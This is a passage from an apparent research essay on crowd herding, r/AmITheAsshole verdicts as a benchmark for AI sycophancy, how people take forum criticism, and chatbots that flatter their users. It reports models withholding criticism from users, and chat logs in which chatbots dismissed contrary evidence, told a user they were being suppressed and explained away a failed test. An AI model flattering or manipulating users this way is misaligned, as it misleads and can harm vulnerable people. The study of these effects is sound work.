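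Later research has produced mixed results. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) cites several experiments in which seeing other people's answers significantly improved group and individual estimates, and others in which it caused herding. As its title suggests, the effect depends largely on people's initial estimates. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people can move towards the most common answers. If those answers are wrong, the group converges on the mistake and appears to agree.

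On a physics forum, copying other readers' reactions probably does little harm when a post repeats a familiar error, because most of the regulars will recognise it. Copying is more of a problem when only two members understand an unusual argument. Most of the first reactions may then come from people who haven't followed it, and later readers will copy those reactions.

### Herding on moral questions

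We might expect people to hold on to their moral opinions more firmly than to a guess about a statistic. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 real dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. They gave 2,159 adults, recruited online, two dilemmas each. Participants decided whether the poster was at fault and rated how sure they were. Some then saw how the forum's commenters had split, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. No one saw the commenters' arguments. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

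In the control group, participants changed their verdict or became less sure of it in 5.3% of judgements. Among people who saw only the split, the figure was 15.9%. It was 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

Seeing the split also hardened opinions. Confidence rose in 25.9% of the judgements where it could still rise, compared with 8.6% in the control group. One participant, who had also seen how certain the commenters were, credited "the power of the crowd" with removing a remaining doubt.

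Most people kept their opinion. Those who wavered may have been reasonable, since learning that most people disagree with you is some evidence that you missed something. But if they then vote, the count partly includes earlier votes twice, once directly and once through their influence on these later voters.

When participants could see how opinion was split and how certain each side was, they were less likely to waver if their own side sounded sure. The other side's certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could protect a minority that is right or prevent a mistaken person from being corrected.

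The experiment measured only immediate reactions to a simple chart, and commenters had been closely divided on most of the dilemmas. Opinions may move less when nearly everyone starts on the same side. Readers of a real thread also see people's reasons, which could either make them less likely to copy others or give them an excuse to do so.

### How a pile-on grows

In a pile-on, later critics mostly repeat earlier ones, often more angrily. Approval from other users seems to encourage the anger. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. People who received positive feedback, such as likes and shares, for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported this finding.

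A summary by the British Psychological Society, *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, reports that people with politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares. A forum of reasonable people could therefore become harsher if its members kept rewarding harsh replies. However, Brady and colleagues studied Twitter, and up-votes on a forum with strict rules about evidence might reward something other than harshness.

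Readers also tend to overestimate how angry other people are. In another study, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about messages they had just posted, and asked other people to judge that outrage from the messages alone. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the users reported. Someone deciding how strongly to respond may therefore match a level of anger that the earlier critics never felt.

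*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (2017) suggests how a pile-on could then grow. A few people condemn someone, others happen to see this and join in, and still more people see the larger group. The researchers propose this as a possible explanation of online shaming for future experiments to test, so it is weaker evidence than the Twitter results.

The most widely read cases are also unusual. According to a 2024 review, *Morality in the anthropocene*, wrongs people learn about online provoke more outrage than those they see in person, probably because the online ones are more extreme. A forum member who has just read five shocking stories may have too little patience with an ordinary quarrel about washing-up.

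### When onlookers side with the offender

A large pile-on can also make the critics in it less persuasive. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin reported six studies with 3,377 participants. Participants saw a racist, sexist or unpatriotic post with outraged comments, then rated their impression of one of the commenters. They thought worse of that commenter when more people had joined in, even though the comment was identical.

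The change came from sympathy for the person under attack. An objection to a racist remark that looks principled from one person can look like bullying when many people make it. Even if each reply is proportionate, the total can seem excessive.

A pile-on can therefore mislead readers in two opposite ways. Some will count copied complaints as separate judgements, while others will feel sorry for the target and dismiss the criticism, even where it is correct. For someone whose theory is wrong, one polite reply that identifies the faulty step is probably more useful than the same reply followed by 50 insults, because the insults give other readers a reason to side with the theory's author.

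### How r/AmITheAsshole reaches a verdict

All these problems could affect r/AmITheAsshole, which matters because researchers often use its verdicts to measure social sycophancy.

Commenters begin their replies with a label, mainly YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"). Other labels are for blaming everyone, blaming no one, or asking for more information. Only direct replies to the post count. The label in the reply with the most votes becomes the verdict, as *Morality in the mundane* (2023) and WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA* explain. A bot attaches the verdict to the post after 18 hours.

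One comment, usually an early one, therefore determines the label. In the bot's records for November 2022 to early April 2023, the comment that finished on top appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. The top comment's author earned a point towards a joke rank such as "Supreme Court Just-ass", which gave regulars a reason to answer quickly and write what the crowd would like.

Later readers arrive after much of the voting has happened. The Ringer (2020) describes a post about a couple who wanted to name their daughter after Captain Phasma, a *Star Wars* character. The post was four hours old and already had almost 5,000 up-votes. A reader who disagrees with the crowd at that point can still comment, but has little chance of changing the label.

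An early comment can be right, and in an obvious case almost anyone would have written the same thing. The method matters more in close cases, where a one-word label doesn't show how divided or how certain the commenters were. In one post, the poster had called a friend fat after the friend called the poster a twig. Chen and colleagues counted 54% of the verdicts against the poster and 46% in favour. Only 39% of the commenters who blamed the poster sounded certain, compared with 90% of those who didn't.

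Chen and colleagues counted comments rather than votes, partly because votes tend to be heavily skewed towards the majority or official verdict. They attribute this skew to people following one another. A score of 5,000 to 100 may therefore come from a thread whose commenters were fairly evenly divided.

The direct way to test whether a story would get the same verdict twice would be to post it to several separate copies of the forum. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a similar experiment with music. They sent thousands of people to separate copies of a download site, each showing only its own visitors' choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. If moral verdicts follow the same pattern, the forum is probably consistent about outrageous conduct and much less consistent about ordinary quarrels.

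### Who the judges are

In August 2019 more than 15,000 of the forum's users answered a survey for VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?'*. About 77% were between 18 and 34, 3.4% were 45 or older, and 63% were women. Just under 70% had never married. More than 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe. About three quarters placed themselves on the left.

Only about 1.5% of subscribers chose to take the survey. One moderator suspected that the angry teenage boys he often dealt with were less likely to have answered. The survey is also more than seven years old. It still suggests that many of the people judging a dispute about a marriage or an elderly parent have never been in that position.

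More than half of the respondents had never posted or commented, but they could still vote, so the people choosing the top comment may differ from those writing the arguments. Asked for their main reason for visiting, 43% said they enjoyed considering moral questions privately, 39% said they found the posts entertaining, and only 2.7% said they wanted to help the poster.

Some of the harshness comes from readers' own histories. A moderator told VICE that people get angry because a post reminds them of times when someone wronged them, and they react as if the poster had done it. Their anger is therefore weak evidence about the poster's behaviour.

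Abuse may be even less informative. Some posters whom the forum had cleared still received abusive private messages, according to Mic's *Reddit's Am I the Asshole forum has become a hotbed of actual assholes*. If people send abuse regardless of the verdict, receiving it isn't evidence that a poster did wrong. Moderators can remove insulting comments, but complaints about private messages go to Reddit's staff.

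### One side of the story

Forum users who judge a dispute hear only from the poster. They can't question the other person, such as a flatmate or mother-in-law, or check whether the poster left out the worst part. The psychologist Peter Ditto told VICE that people usually explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. A post tells readers about the poster's circumstances, and Ditto said outsiders who get the same information as you "tend to think like you".

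This helps explain why a forum with a harsh reputation sides with most people who post. In the bot's records from 2022–23, about 72% of posts received NTA and 16% received YTA. Someone who asks the forum for a second opinion after an assistant approves will therefore most likely get approval again, based on the same one-sided account.

Some posters want reassurance. Carson, a young man who spoke to WHYY, had received a phone case as a present when his parents bought a car for someone else in the family. He didn't really think he was in the wrong, and the forum reassured him.

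A poster should usually learn more from a condemnation than from an acquittal, because they chose which facts to include and how to describe them, and most readers still weren't persuaded. A condemnation is less informative if the poster is unusually hard on themselves or has written a confession to attract attention, and strangers can't easily recognise either case.

### How often do commenters disagree?

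Cheng and colleagues describe their 2,000 Reddit posts as dilemmas with a "clear human consensus" that the user was wrong. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (August 2026), Li, Menon and colleagues say that posts on the forum "typically lack clear consensus". Both groups were studying sycophancy, so it matters which description is right.

Part of the difference comes from the posts they chose.

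| Sample | How the researchers chose the posts | Evidence about agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2,000 posts | The top comment said YTA | The top comment only |
| Li and colleagues, 200 posts | A sample from an existing collection | A general statement, with no measurement |
| Chen and colleagues, 135 posts | Mostly closely divided posts, by design | In half of them, at least 36% of verdicts were on the losing side |
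| Russo and colleagues, 1,618 posts | Rewritten posts that an AI model did not recognise as coming from the forum | A fairly even spread from split threads to unanimous ones |

The best evidence on how much commenters ordinarily disagree comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They collected posts from the second half of 2024 and kept the individual verdicts, about 32 for each dilemma in the final set. They then grouped the dilemmas by the share of commenters in the majority, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, and found a similar number of dilemmas in each group.

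If agreement is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, it averages about 75%, so a commenter picked at random would disagree with the majority about a quarter of the time. This estimate is rough because the researchers kept only 7.2% of the posts they collected and dropped verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. Still, it is hard to say that the forum usually has a clear consensus or that it usually has none.

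Choosing posts with a YTA verdict does not solve the problem, because the top comment can say YTA when the other commenters are split. The post about the fat friend could have qualified with 46% of commenters on the poster's side. Cheng and colleagues have shown that the most popular comment went against each poster, but not that nearly everyone agreed with it.

This affects the size of the gap between models and people. The models sided with these posters 51% of the time, while the human figure was zero because of how the posts were selected. If a quarter of commenters typically sided with the poster, a fairer human figure would be about 25%, and the gap would be about half as large. The true figure for condemned posters could be higher than 25%, since the forum's commenters favour the poster more often than not.

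Disagreement among commenters probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Suppose that 40% of the 2,000 posts were close calls and the models sided with the poster in all of them. The models would still have to side with the poster in about 18% of the clear cases to reach 51% overall.

### Is siding with the poster always flattery?

A model that sides with the poster isn't always flattering them. In the 54–46 case, nearly half of the commenters also sided with the poster, and they had no reason to please a stranger, so a model that agreed with them would be taking a reasonable side in a real disagreement.

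A forum's verdict also depends on its members' values. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms, and the 2019 survey suggests those of an even narrower group. Its respondents cared most about harm and fairness and least about purity. People who put family duty first might approve of a user who missed a friend's wedding to look after a parent, while a young, mostly unmarried crowd might not. A model that sided with that user would contradict the forum without necessarily flattering them.

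A general lean towards approval is more suspicious. Russo and colleagues found that models matched commenters well when nearly all the commenters agreed, but much less well when they were divided. On the divided posts, even the best models often gave the same answer every time, usually "Acceptable". The good results on the clear cases are also less reassuring than they look, because most verdicts on the forum favour the poster. If most of the clear cases did too, a model that approved of everybody would have done well on them.

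Li and colleagues tried to avoid using the forum's verdict, because a gap between models and people could come from different moral views instead of flattery. They asked each of seven models to comment on the actions of an unnamed narrator in a post, and also to reply to the same post as a message from its user. If a model criticises a stranger but not its user for the same conduct, that is evidence of flattery regardless of the crowd's opinion.

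In one example, the narrator served on a jury, recognised the defendant as someone who used to be "a huge jerk" at college, and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. When the story was about a stranger, the model called this highly unethical and potentially illegal, but when the user told it as their own, the model said it must have been a surprising experience and mentioned that jurors should be impartial.

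Across the posts, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements. They seldom changed in the other direction, and Claude never did.

This is better evidence of flattery than a disagreement with Reddit, but the two versions differed in another way. The researchers asked the model to evaluate the narrator in one version, but gave it only the post in the user's version. Some models may have left out a judgement because nobody had asked for one, and the researchers counted a reply that avoided the issue as not finding fault.

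A further test largely avoids that problem. The researchers changed only what the models were told about the user's recent emotions, which had no bearing on whether the user had behaved badly. On average, the share of criticism that the models withheld rose by 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely and by 10.3 points when they were distressed. It also rose by 7.8 points when the user was joyful, so the models were responding to more than signs of vulnerability.

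The models' judgements of strangers are no more authoritative than the forum's. Claude found fault in 94% of the posts and Qwen in 58%, so if there is a right answer, at least one of them must often have been wrong. A model can judge poorly without flattering anyone, and comparing the two versions detects only the flattery.

### Why the gap matters even if the forum is wrong

Cheng and colleagues reply that they used people's answers to measure how far the models' answers differ from people's, not to define how a model ought to behave. That comparison doesn't require the forum to be right.

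People who ask about a quarrel often want to know how it looks to someone else, for example to decide whether to apologise. If an assistant approves of their conduct far more often than other people would, it will lead them to expect a friendlier reception than they are likely to get. A crowd can help correct that expectation even if its moral reasoning is poor.

How well a forum's verdict predicts the reactions of the people involved depends on whether the crowd resembles them. Thousands of young North Americans may be a good guide to what a flatmate in Chicago will think, but a poor guide to how a grandmother in Seoul will react. The comparison with AI models is therefore more convincing when different groups of people give similar answers. For Cheng and colleagues' general advice questions, some of the human answers came from professional columnists, and the models were again much more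 approving than the humans.

But an average gap can't show which verdict is right in an individual case. When an assistant clears a user and a forum condemns them, the user knows that assistants are generally too lenient and that forum votes exaggerate agreement. To decide which verdict to believe, the user has to read the replies, including the unpopular ones, and look for a fact or point of view that the assistant left out.

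## Do people change their minds when a forum tells them they are wrong?

Criticism on a forum can warn other readers about an error, get the author to correct the text, or change what the author believes. Any one of these can happen without the others. On Stack Overflow, the comment that scored three times as high as the faulty answer above it warned readers, but the answer stayed marked as accepted. When an editor deletes an invented sentence from Wikipedia, the article improves, but the sentence's writer may still believe it. An author can also give up a theory in private and leave the old post online.

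Uptake is any change a person makes because of criticism, such as correcting a text or changing a belief. Someone who comes to a forum with a claimed breakthrough that a chatbot has praised for weeks mainly needs to change a belief. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they rely on what people say they believe or on what people do next.

### Getting authors to fix a post

People seem fairly willing to correct a post, at least before they publish it. Post Guidance is a Reddit tool that checks a draft against a community's rules and alerts the user to problems while they are still writing. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment in which posts by users who had the tool received 36% more up-votes and 29% more comments than posts by users who didn't, and readers reported them to moderators about 9% less often.

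Some of that gain was probably a loss for the other posts, since both groups were competing for the same readers. An automatic check can also identify only missing details, not a false theory. But authors received the advice privately, before they had anything to defend in public, whereas most forum criticism comes after they have posted.

### People who ask for criticism

The best record of forum members changing their minds comes from r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and accept that they may be wrong. If a reply changes their view, they answer it with the Greek letter delta and explain why. Researchers can therefore see which arguments posters say changed their minds.

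*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) analysed about 20,000 of these discussions. Among those with at least ten replies from critics and at least one from the poster, about 70% ended without the poster awarding a delta for a changed view.

These posters had volunteered for criticism on a forum with strict rules about the quality of replies. Authors who post a theory in the hope of recognition will probably change their minds less often. A delta shows that an argument persuaded someone, but not that it was right.

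Posters were more likely to change their view when more people argued with them, although each extra critic added less. To test whether the number of critics or the variety of their arguments mattered, Tan and colleagues compared exchanges of the same length that each grew from a single opening reply, where everyone was usually discussing the same point. Exchanges with one critic led to a delta more often than those with several. Extra critics therefore seem to help by bringing different arguments rather than by supporting one already made. Alternatively, weak opening replies may attract more helpers.

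Some back-and-forth was associated with success, but critics who replied to the same poster five times almost never received a delta, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. The first two critics were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, even when they were new to the forum. If a critic hasn't persuaded the poster after a few exchanges, it is probably better to let someone with a different argument try.

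### Which replies worked

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with a similarly worded unsuccessful one from the same discussion. The successful replies were longer and calmer, and contained more links, examples and hedges such as "it could be the case". They also used more words that the poster hadn't used, perhaps because they raised points the poster hadn't considered.

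One poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. A critic asked who would define recklessness and how insurers would decide who was at fault. A second critic described driving at 65 miles an hour, coming up behind a car doing 40, and barely having time to react. The poster gave the second critic the delta, which marks a changed view. Both objections were reasonable, but drivers can check the second against their own experience.

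Wording explains only part of the difference. A program that compared the words in each reply with those in the original post identified the successful reply in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for using the length of the reply alone. Tan and colleagues say they can't tell whether any of these features caused the success. People who include links and hedges may be more careful thinkers with better arguments.

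### Does it help to sound less certain?

An experiment on hedged corrections suggests that this caution is justified. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) asked 2,228 Americans to imagine they were on social media and to say which headlines they would share. The 1,589 who chose a false one then saw a public comment correcting them. The comment began with either "No way do I believe this article" or "I'm not sure about this article", and both versions linked to the fact-checking site Snopes.

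Participants found the hedged comment more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of its author. But they weren't clearly more likely to reply to it, accept the correction in their reply, or say they now believed the story less. Across all versions, people rated the story as somewhat less accurate than they had at first. Those who did better on a test of analytic thinking, or who described themselves as more open-minded, accepted the correction more readily whatever its style.

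This is one of the few experiments that varied a critic's tone while keeping the criticism the same. But participants hadn't actually shared anything, so they had no audience to be embarrassed in front of, and the direct comment was blunt but not insulting. Martel and colleagues also warn that their estimates weren't precise enough to rule out a difference.

They also varied the amount of explanation, again with no clear effect. But the longer version said only that the headline came from a website that makes up stories on purpose. It didn't point to anything wrong in the story itself, and participants found it no more informative than the short version. We can therefore learn little from this result about criticism that points to a specific error, such as a faulty line in a proof.

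### Corrections in public

Correcting people in front of a real audience can have unwelcome effects. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. They created automated accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to reply politely that the story might not be true, with a link to Snopes.

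Over the next 24 hours, the accuracy of the news sources the users retweeted fell by about 1%, the partisan slant rose by a little over 1%, and the language was about 3% more toxic, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* The tweets that users wrote themselves did not get worse.

David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that the public correction made people think about embarrassment and other social matters instead of accuracy. Retweeting takes very little thought, so distracted people do it more carelessly, whereas people spend longer on their own tweets. The result was slightly stronger when the correction came from someone who appeared to support the same party, so political hostility doesn't seem to explain it.

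Mosleh and colleagues measured what else the users shared, so their experiment doesn't show that anyone believed the false story more strongly afterwards, though people sometimes cite it as proof that corrections backfire. The changes were small, and the researchers tracked them for only a day. Their results are compatible with those of Martel and colleagues, since a person can quietly come to doubt a story and still be irritated or distracted by the way they were corrected.

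All the corrections were polite, so rudeness can't have caused the decline. An author may react badly to being corrected publicly on a forum even if every critic behaves well.

### People who see someone else corrected

Corrections also have modest effects on other readers, though we might expect them to accept a correction more easily than the author, who has more to lose. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In Brazil and India, short corrections from other users slightly reduced people's belief in false claims and their willingness to share them, but many of these reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The effects were even smaller in the United Kingdom.

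A brief "this is false" under a post therefore protects readers less than its writer might hope. On a specialist forum, a longer reply that explains the error could be more effective, especially among readers who know the subject, but this experiment didn't test that.

Rudeness may not make a correction less effective for onlookers. Martel and colleagues mention an experiment by Leticia Bode, Emily Vraga and Melissa Tully (2020) that compared uncivil, neutral and affirming corrections and found no clear difference in how well they worked. Sawaoka and Monin found that people thought worse of a critic who was part of an outraged crowd, but they asked about the critic, not about whether a factual claim was true. Both findings can hold, because readers can dislike a critic's manners and still notice that the critic is right.

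### What harsh feedback does to the person who receives it

Rudeness seems to matter more to the person being criticized. The psychologist Robert Baron tested this in *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988). Some students received specific, considerate criticism of their work, while others received vague, harsh criticism that blamed their own shortcomings. The second group felt angrier and more tense, and said they would be more inclined to resist or avoid the critic in future disagreements. In a further experiment, students who received the harsh criticism set themselves lower goals and had less confidence in their ability on later tasks.

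Baron's experiments show that the form of criticism matters, but they don't isolate the effect of rudeness. The harsh criticism was also less specific, so some of the damage may have come from people not knowing what to fix. Many insulting forum comments, such as "this is word salad", also lack specifics.

In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 results from earlier studies. On average, feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate gain. But in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the difference.

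According to one theory, feedback becomes less useful as it draws attention away from the task and towards the person. An insult does this by making the author think about their standing instead of their argument, and so does praise such as "you're a genius". A chatbot's flattery and a forum's contempt could therefore have a similar effect, turning the conversation towards the author's ability and away from the argument. However, the theory is about performance on tasks, and an author could get better at a task without giving up a false belief.

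### Down-votes and toxic comments

A down-vote is negative feedback without an insult or explanation. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied how down-votes affect commenters, using 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four news sites. They paired users who had similar histories and had written comments of similar quality, but where readers had received one comment well and the other badly. They then compared what the two users wrote next.

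Users whose comments were poorly received wrote worse comments afterwards, posted more often, and were more likely to downvote other people. Good receptions had no comparable benefit. Users who had received no votes were the most likely to leave.

The comparison depends on a program that judged each comment's quality from its words, and the program's scores matched human ratings only loosely. Readers may have voted down some comments for faults the program missed, and the users' comments may have been getting worse anyway. These were also arguments under news stories, and votes might mean more to an author when they come from knowledgeable readers discussing a proof.

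By contrast, Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors improved after others undid their work. Those editors could usually read the reason, whereas a commenter with 20 down-votes has to guess it. If that explains the difference, a forum can help authors learn more by giving reasons than by making its feedback less negative.

Toxic (abusive or insulting) comments appear to drive people away. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), Ivan Smirnov, Camelia Oprea and Markus Strohmaier analysed 57 million comments on editors' personal discussion pages in six languages. After receiving a toxic comment, editors were active for half a day to two days less than expected in the short term, and they were more likely to leave altogether.

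This is only a correlation. Toxic comments often arrive during a dispute, and a dispute might make an editor stop contributing even if nobody is abusive. Smirnov and colleagues also measured activity, not whether editors accepted the criticism. But an author with a mistaken theory who leaves a forum after an insult won't read any further criticism there, and can still talk to the chatbot.

### When the assistant answers the critics

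Most of this research is older than ChatGPT. In 2016, someone criticized on a forum had to think of a reply or admit, at least privately, that they didn't have one. Today a user can paste the criticism into the assistant that praised their idea and get a fluent rebuttal in seconds.

The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of chat logs collected from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Nine of the people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light.

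While discussing with a chatbot whether AI was conscious, one person cited articles and what people they knew had told them as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed both, then persuaded the person that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". After that, the person could see further objections from outsiders as part of the suppression.

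This person did what advisers usually recommend. They consulted other sources, found disagreement and took it seriously enough to raise it. But they asked the chatbot to judge a dispute about its own claims.

In another exchange, a user's idea had apparently failed a practical test that was supposed to produce a factor of a number. The chatbot replied that this did not mean the idea was wrong, only that they were "still in Phase 1 of physical verification". A scientist might reasonably say something similar after one failed experiment, but if the chatbot can always add another phase, no test will count against the idea.

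Some chatbots also claimed to understand their users better than other people did. One promised to keep repeating the user's truth "even if no one else listens". A user who has read that may take a forum's rejection as a sign that the chatbot was right and other people don't understand them.

### How much can 19 chat logs show?

Moore, Anthis and colleagues had an AI model label every message, and it marked an average of 2.7% of each person's chatbot messages as explaining away evidence. That figure isn't reliable. Human raters checked 20 messages for this behaviour, including ten that the model had picked out at first, and most raters didn't see it in any of them. The final count used a stricter threshold, under which the model wouldn't have picked any of the 20, so this check didn't confirm any of the messages behind the figure. The individual cases are better evidence, because the researchers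 read those logs themselves.

The sample also had no comparison group, and everyone in it had reported harm or had a relative who did. Two of the 19 people supplied nearly half the messages. Where the logs recorded the model, about 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which newer models have improved on. The researchers had no medical diagnoses for the participants, and the logs don't show everything people read or heard elsewhere.

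How people entered the study matters most for judging whether they accept correction. Someone who posted a chatbot-approved theory on a physics forum, learned about the mistake and dropped the theory the same day would have had little reason to contact a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The study can therefore show how criticism fails, but not how often. Many of the participants must also have changed their minds eventually, since they came to see their experience as harmful, but counts of message types don't show what persuaded them.

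A member of the discussion site Science Forums called Eise started a thread titled *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*. Another member gave their impression there of a wave of people who were "impervious to criticism, because the chatbot has egged them on". The site's rules allow AI-generated content only in its speculation section, and don't let anyone use it to support an argument in discussions.

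These members see the posters who stay and argue, but they cannot count those who read the replies and quietly gave up. One also pointed out that people who claimed to have revolutionized physics were just as sure of themselves before chatbots existed. No published study appears to have measured how often posters answer their critics with AI-generated text, or whether those who do are harder to persuade.

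Assistants don't always take the user's side. Eise tried to make ChatGPT argue that time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in Einstein's theory of relativity, was inconsistent. ChatGPT declined to support the claim, and when Eise asked specifically for arguments, it kept describing them as only a sceptic's view. But Eise didn't believe the claim and hadn't spent weeks developing it with ChatGPT, whereas the people in the chat logs had often been talking to their chatbots for months.

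### Why a rebuttal can undo a good criticism

An assistant's rebuttal can weaken the effect of a valid objection. For example, a user is 99% sure of a false theory when a critic shows that it implies 4 equals 5. This should lower her confidence to about 9%, but when she asks her assistant about the objection, it confidently defends the theory.

Suppose she thinks the assistant is a fair judge that would defend a correct theory 90% of the time and an incorrect one 10% of the time. Its defence multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by nine, and her confidence rises from 9% to about 47%. If she asks again and counts the second defence as separate evidence, her confidence reaches 89%.

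If the assistant would actually defend 99% of correct theories and 95% of incorrect ones, its defence is almost worthless as evidence, and she should have stayed at about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a user can consider a decisive criticism, reason carefully, and still cancel its effect by overestimating how often her assistant would admit that the theory was wrong.

The assistant's reply could still contain a good argument, because critics on forums make mistakes too. The user has to judge the argument, ideally by asking the critic about the exact step in dispute. That works only while the critic keeps replying, and the critic will usually stop first, because generated text takes much longer to answer than to produce. On r/ChangeMyView, long exchanges almost never ended in agreement even when people had to write their own replies. A user who mistakes the critic's silence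 for a concession may leave the forum more confident than before.

### Criticism that an author can use

Criticism is more likely to change someone's mind if it identifies a specific fault. In Kluger and DeNisi's theory, comments about the task work better than comments about the person, and down-votes without reasons did not improve later posts. Written arguments alone changed many people's answers in the card-puzzle experiments by Trouche, Sander and Mercier. A specific fault is also harder for an assistant to evade. A chatbot can answer "this isn't real physics" by saying that experts resisted Einstein, but that reply doesn't address the objection that line 4 divides by zero.

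It also helps if the author can check the fault themselves, although a chatbot can explain away a bad result, as it did for the user with the failed test. The critic should therefore get the author to say before the test which result would make them give up the idea, preferably in a public post. If the chatbot responds to a bad result by announcing a new phase, the author can compare that with what they wrote.

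The author also needs a way to back down without humiliation, though the evidence for this is less direct. Rand's explanation of the Twitter results involves embarrassment, and Baron's students became more resistant after harsh criticism, but no experiment here compared critics who offered an easy way out with critics who didn't. On r/ChangeMyView, posters announce at the start that they might be wrong, and awarding a delta makes conceding a normal part of the discussion. Backing down is much harder for someone who has already told their family and a few space agencies about a discovery.

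Critics can make it easier for an author to change their mind by writing about the work and leaving room for an honest mistake. A critic could ask, "Line 4 divides by x minus y, which line 1 sets to zero. Does the result survive without that step?" This is as strict as "you're deluded", and the author can answer it with "good catch". If the author replies with a page of generated text, the critic can ask the same question once more and then stop.

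## Will people who like agreeable assistants go to a critical forum at all?

A forum can't correct someone who never posts there, and an agreeable assistant gives people several reasons not to. It replies at once and in private, and it usually approves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the agreeable chatbot after a single conversation. If that preference grows with use, the people who most need criticism may be the least likely to go to a critical forum.

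### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied how repeated chatbot use affects people's other relationships. They ran five preregistered experiments with 3,075 adults in the United States. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with different instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass by the model removed any leftover praise. Two of the experiments also had a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning.

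The researchers first asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted much more understanding and encouragement from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much information from either. Another 391 people then discussed a problem with one of the chatbots. They rated the sycophantic version no higher than the neutral one for information, but higher for understanding and encouragement, the kinds of support the first group had wanted much more from someone close to them.

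In the third experiment, 592 people talked to a chatbot and then predicted how the same conversation would go with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to have to work harder to make that person understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough.

In the longest experiment, researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less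 time with other people.

These effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who used the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had made no difference. The difference in expected effort was about the same size. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over a year.

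Ibrahim and colleagues asked about friends and family, so applying their results to strangers on a forum is an inference. Of these results, the feeling of having talked enough seems the most relevant, because someone who considers a matter settled has no reason to post about it. But the sycophantic chatbot had no advantage in giving information, which is what most people want from a physics forum. So someone who wants to know whether a proof works may be less affected than someone who wants to hear that they treated a friend fairly.

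Fear of judgement may also deter people from a critical forum, since its members are there to criticise. Across a series of studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from an AI than from a human.

### Which chatbot people want to keep

In their last experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each talk briefly with all three versions, without labels, and pick the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

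The other 45.4% chose the neutral or the challenging version. The paper's test statistic implies that one of these got about 25% and the other about 20%, so at least about a fifth of the participants wanted to keep talking to the challenging chatbot. These participants were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic chatbot to say that their choice gave the most objective advice.

The participants were choosing a conversation partner for a personal problem, after three exchanges with each. A person might prefer the agreeable chatbot for that and still go elsewhere to have a business plan checked. Even so, the result suggests that trying criticism may not lead users to seek it out, since most participants chose something else right after trying it.

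### Better under pressure, but less liked

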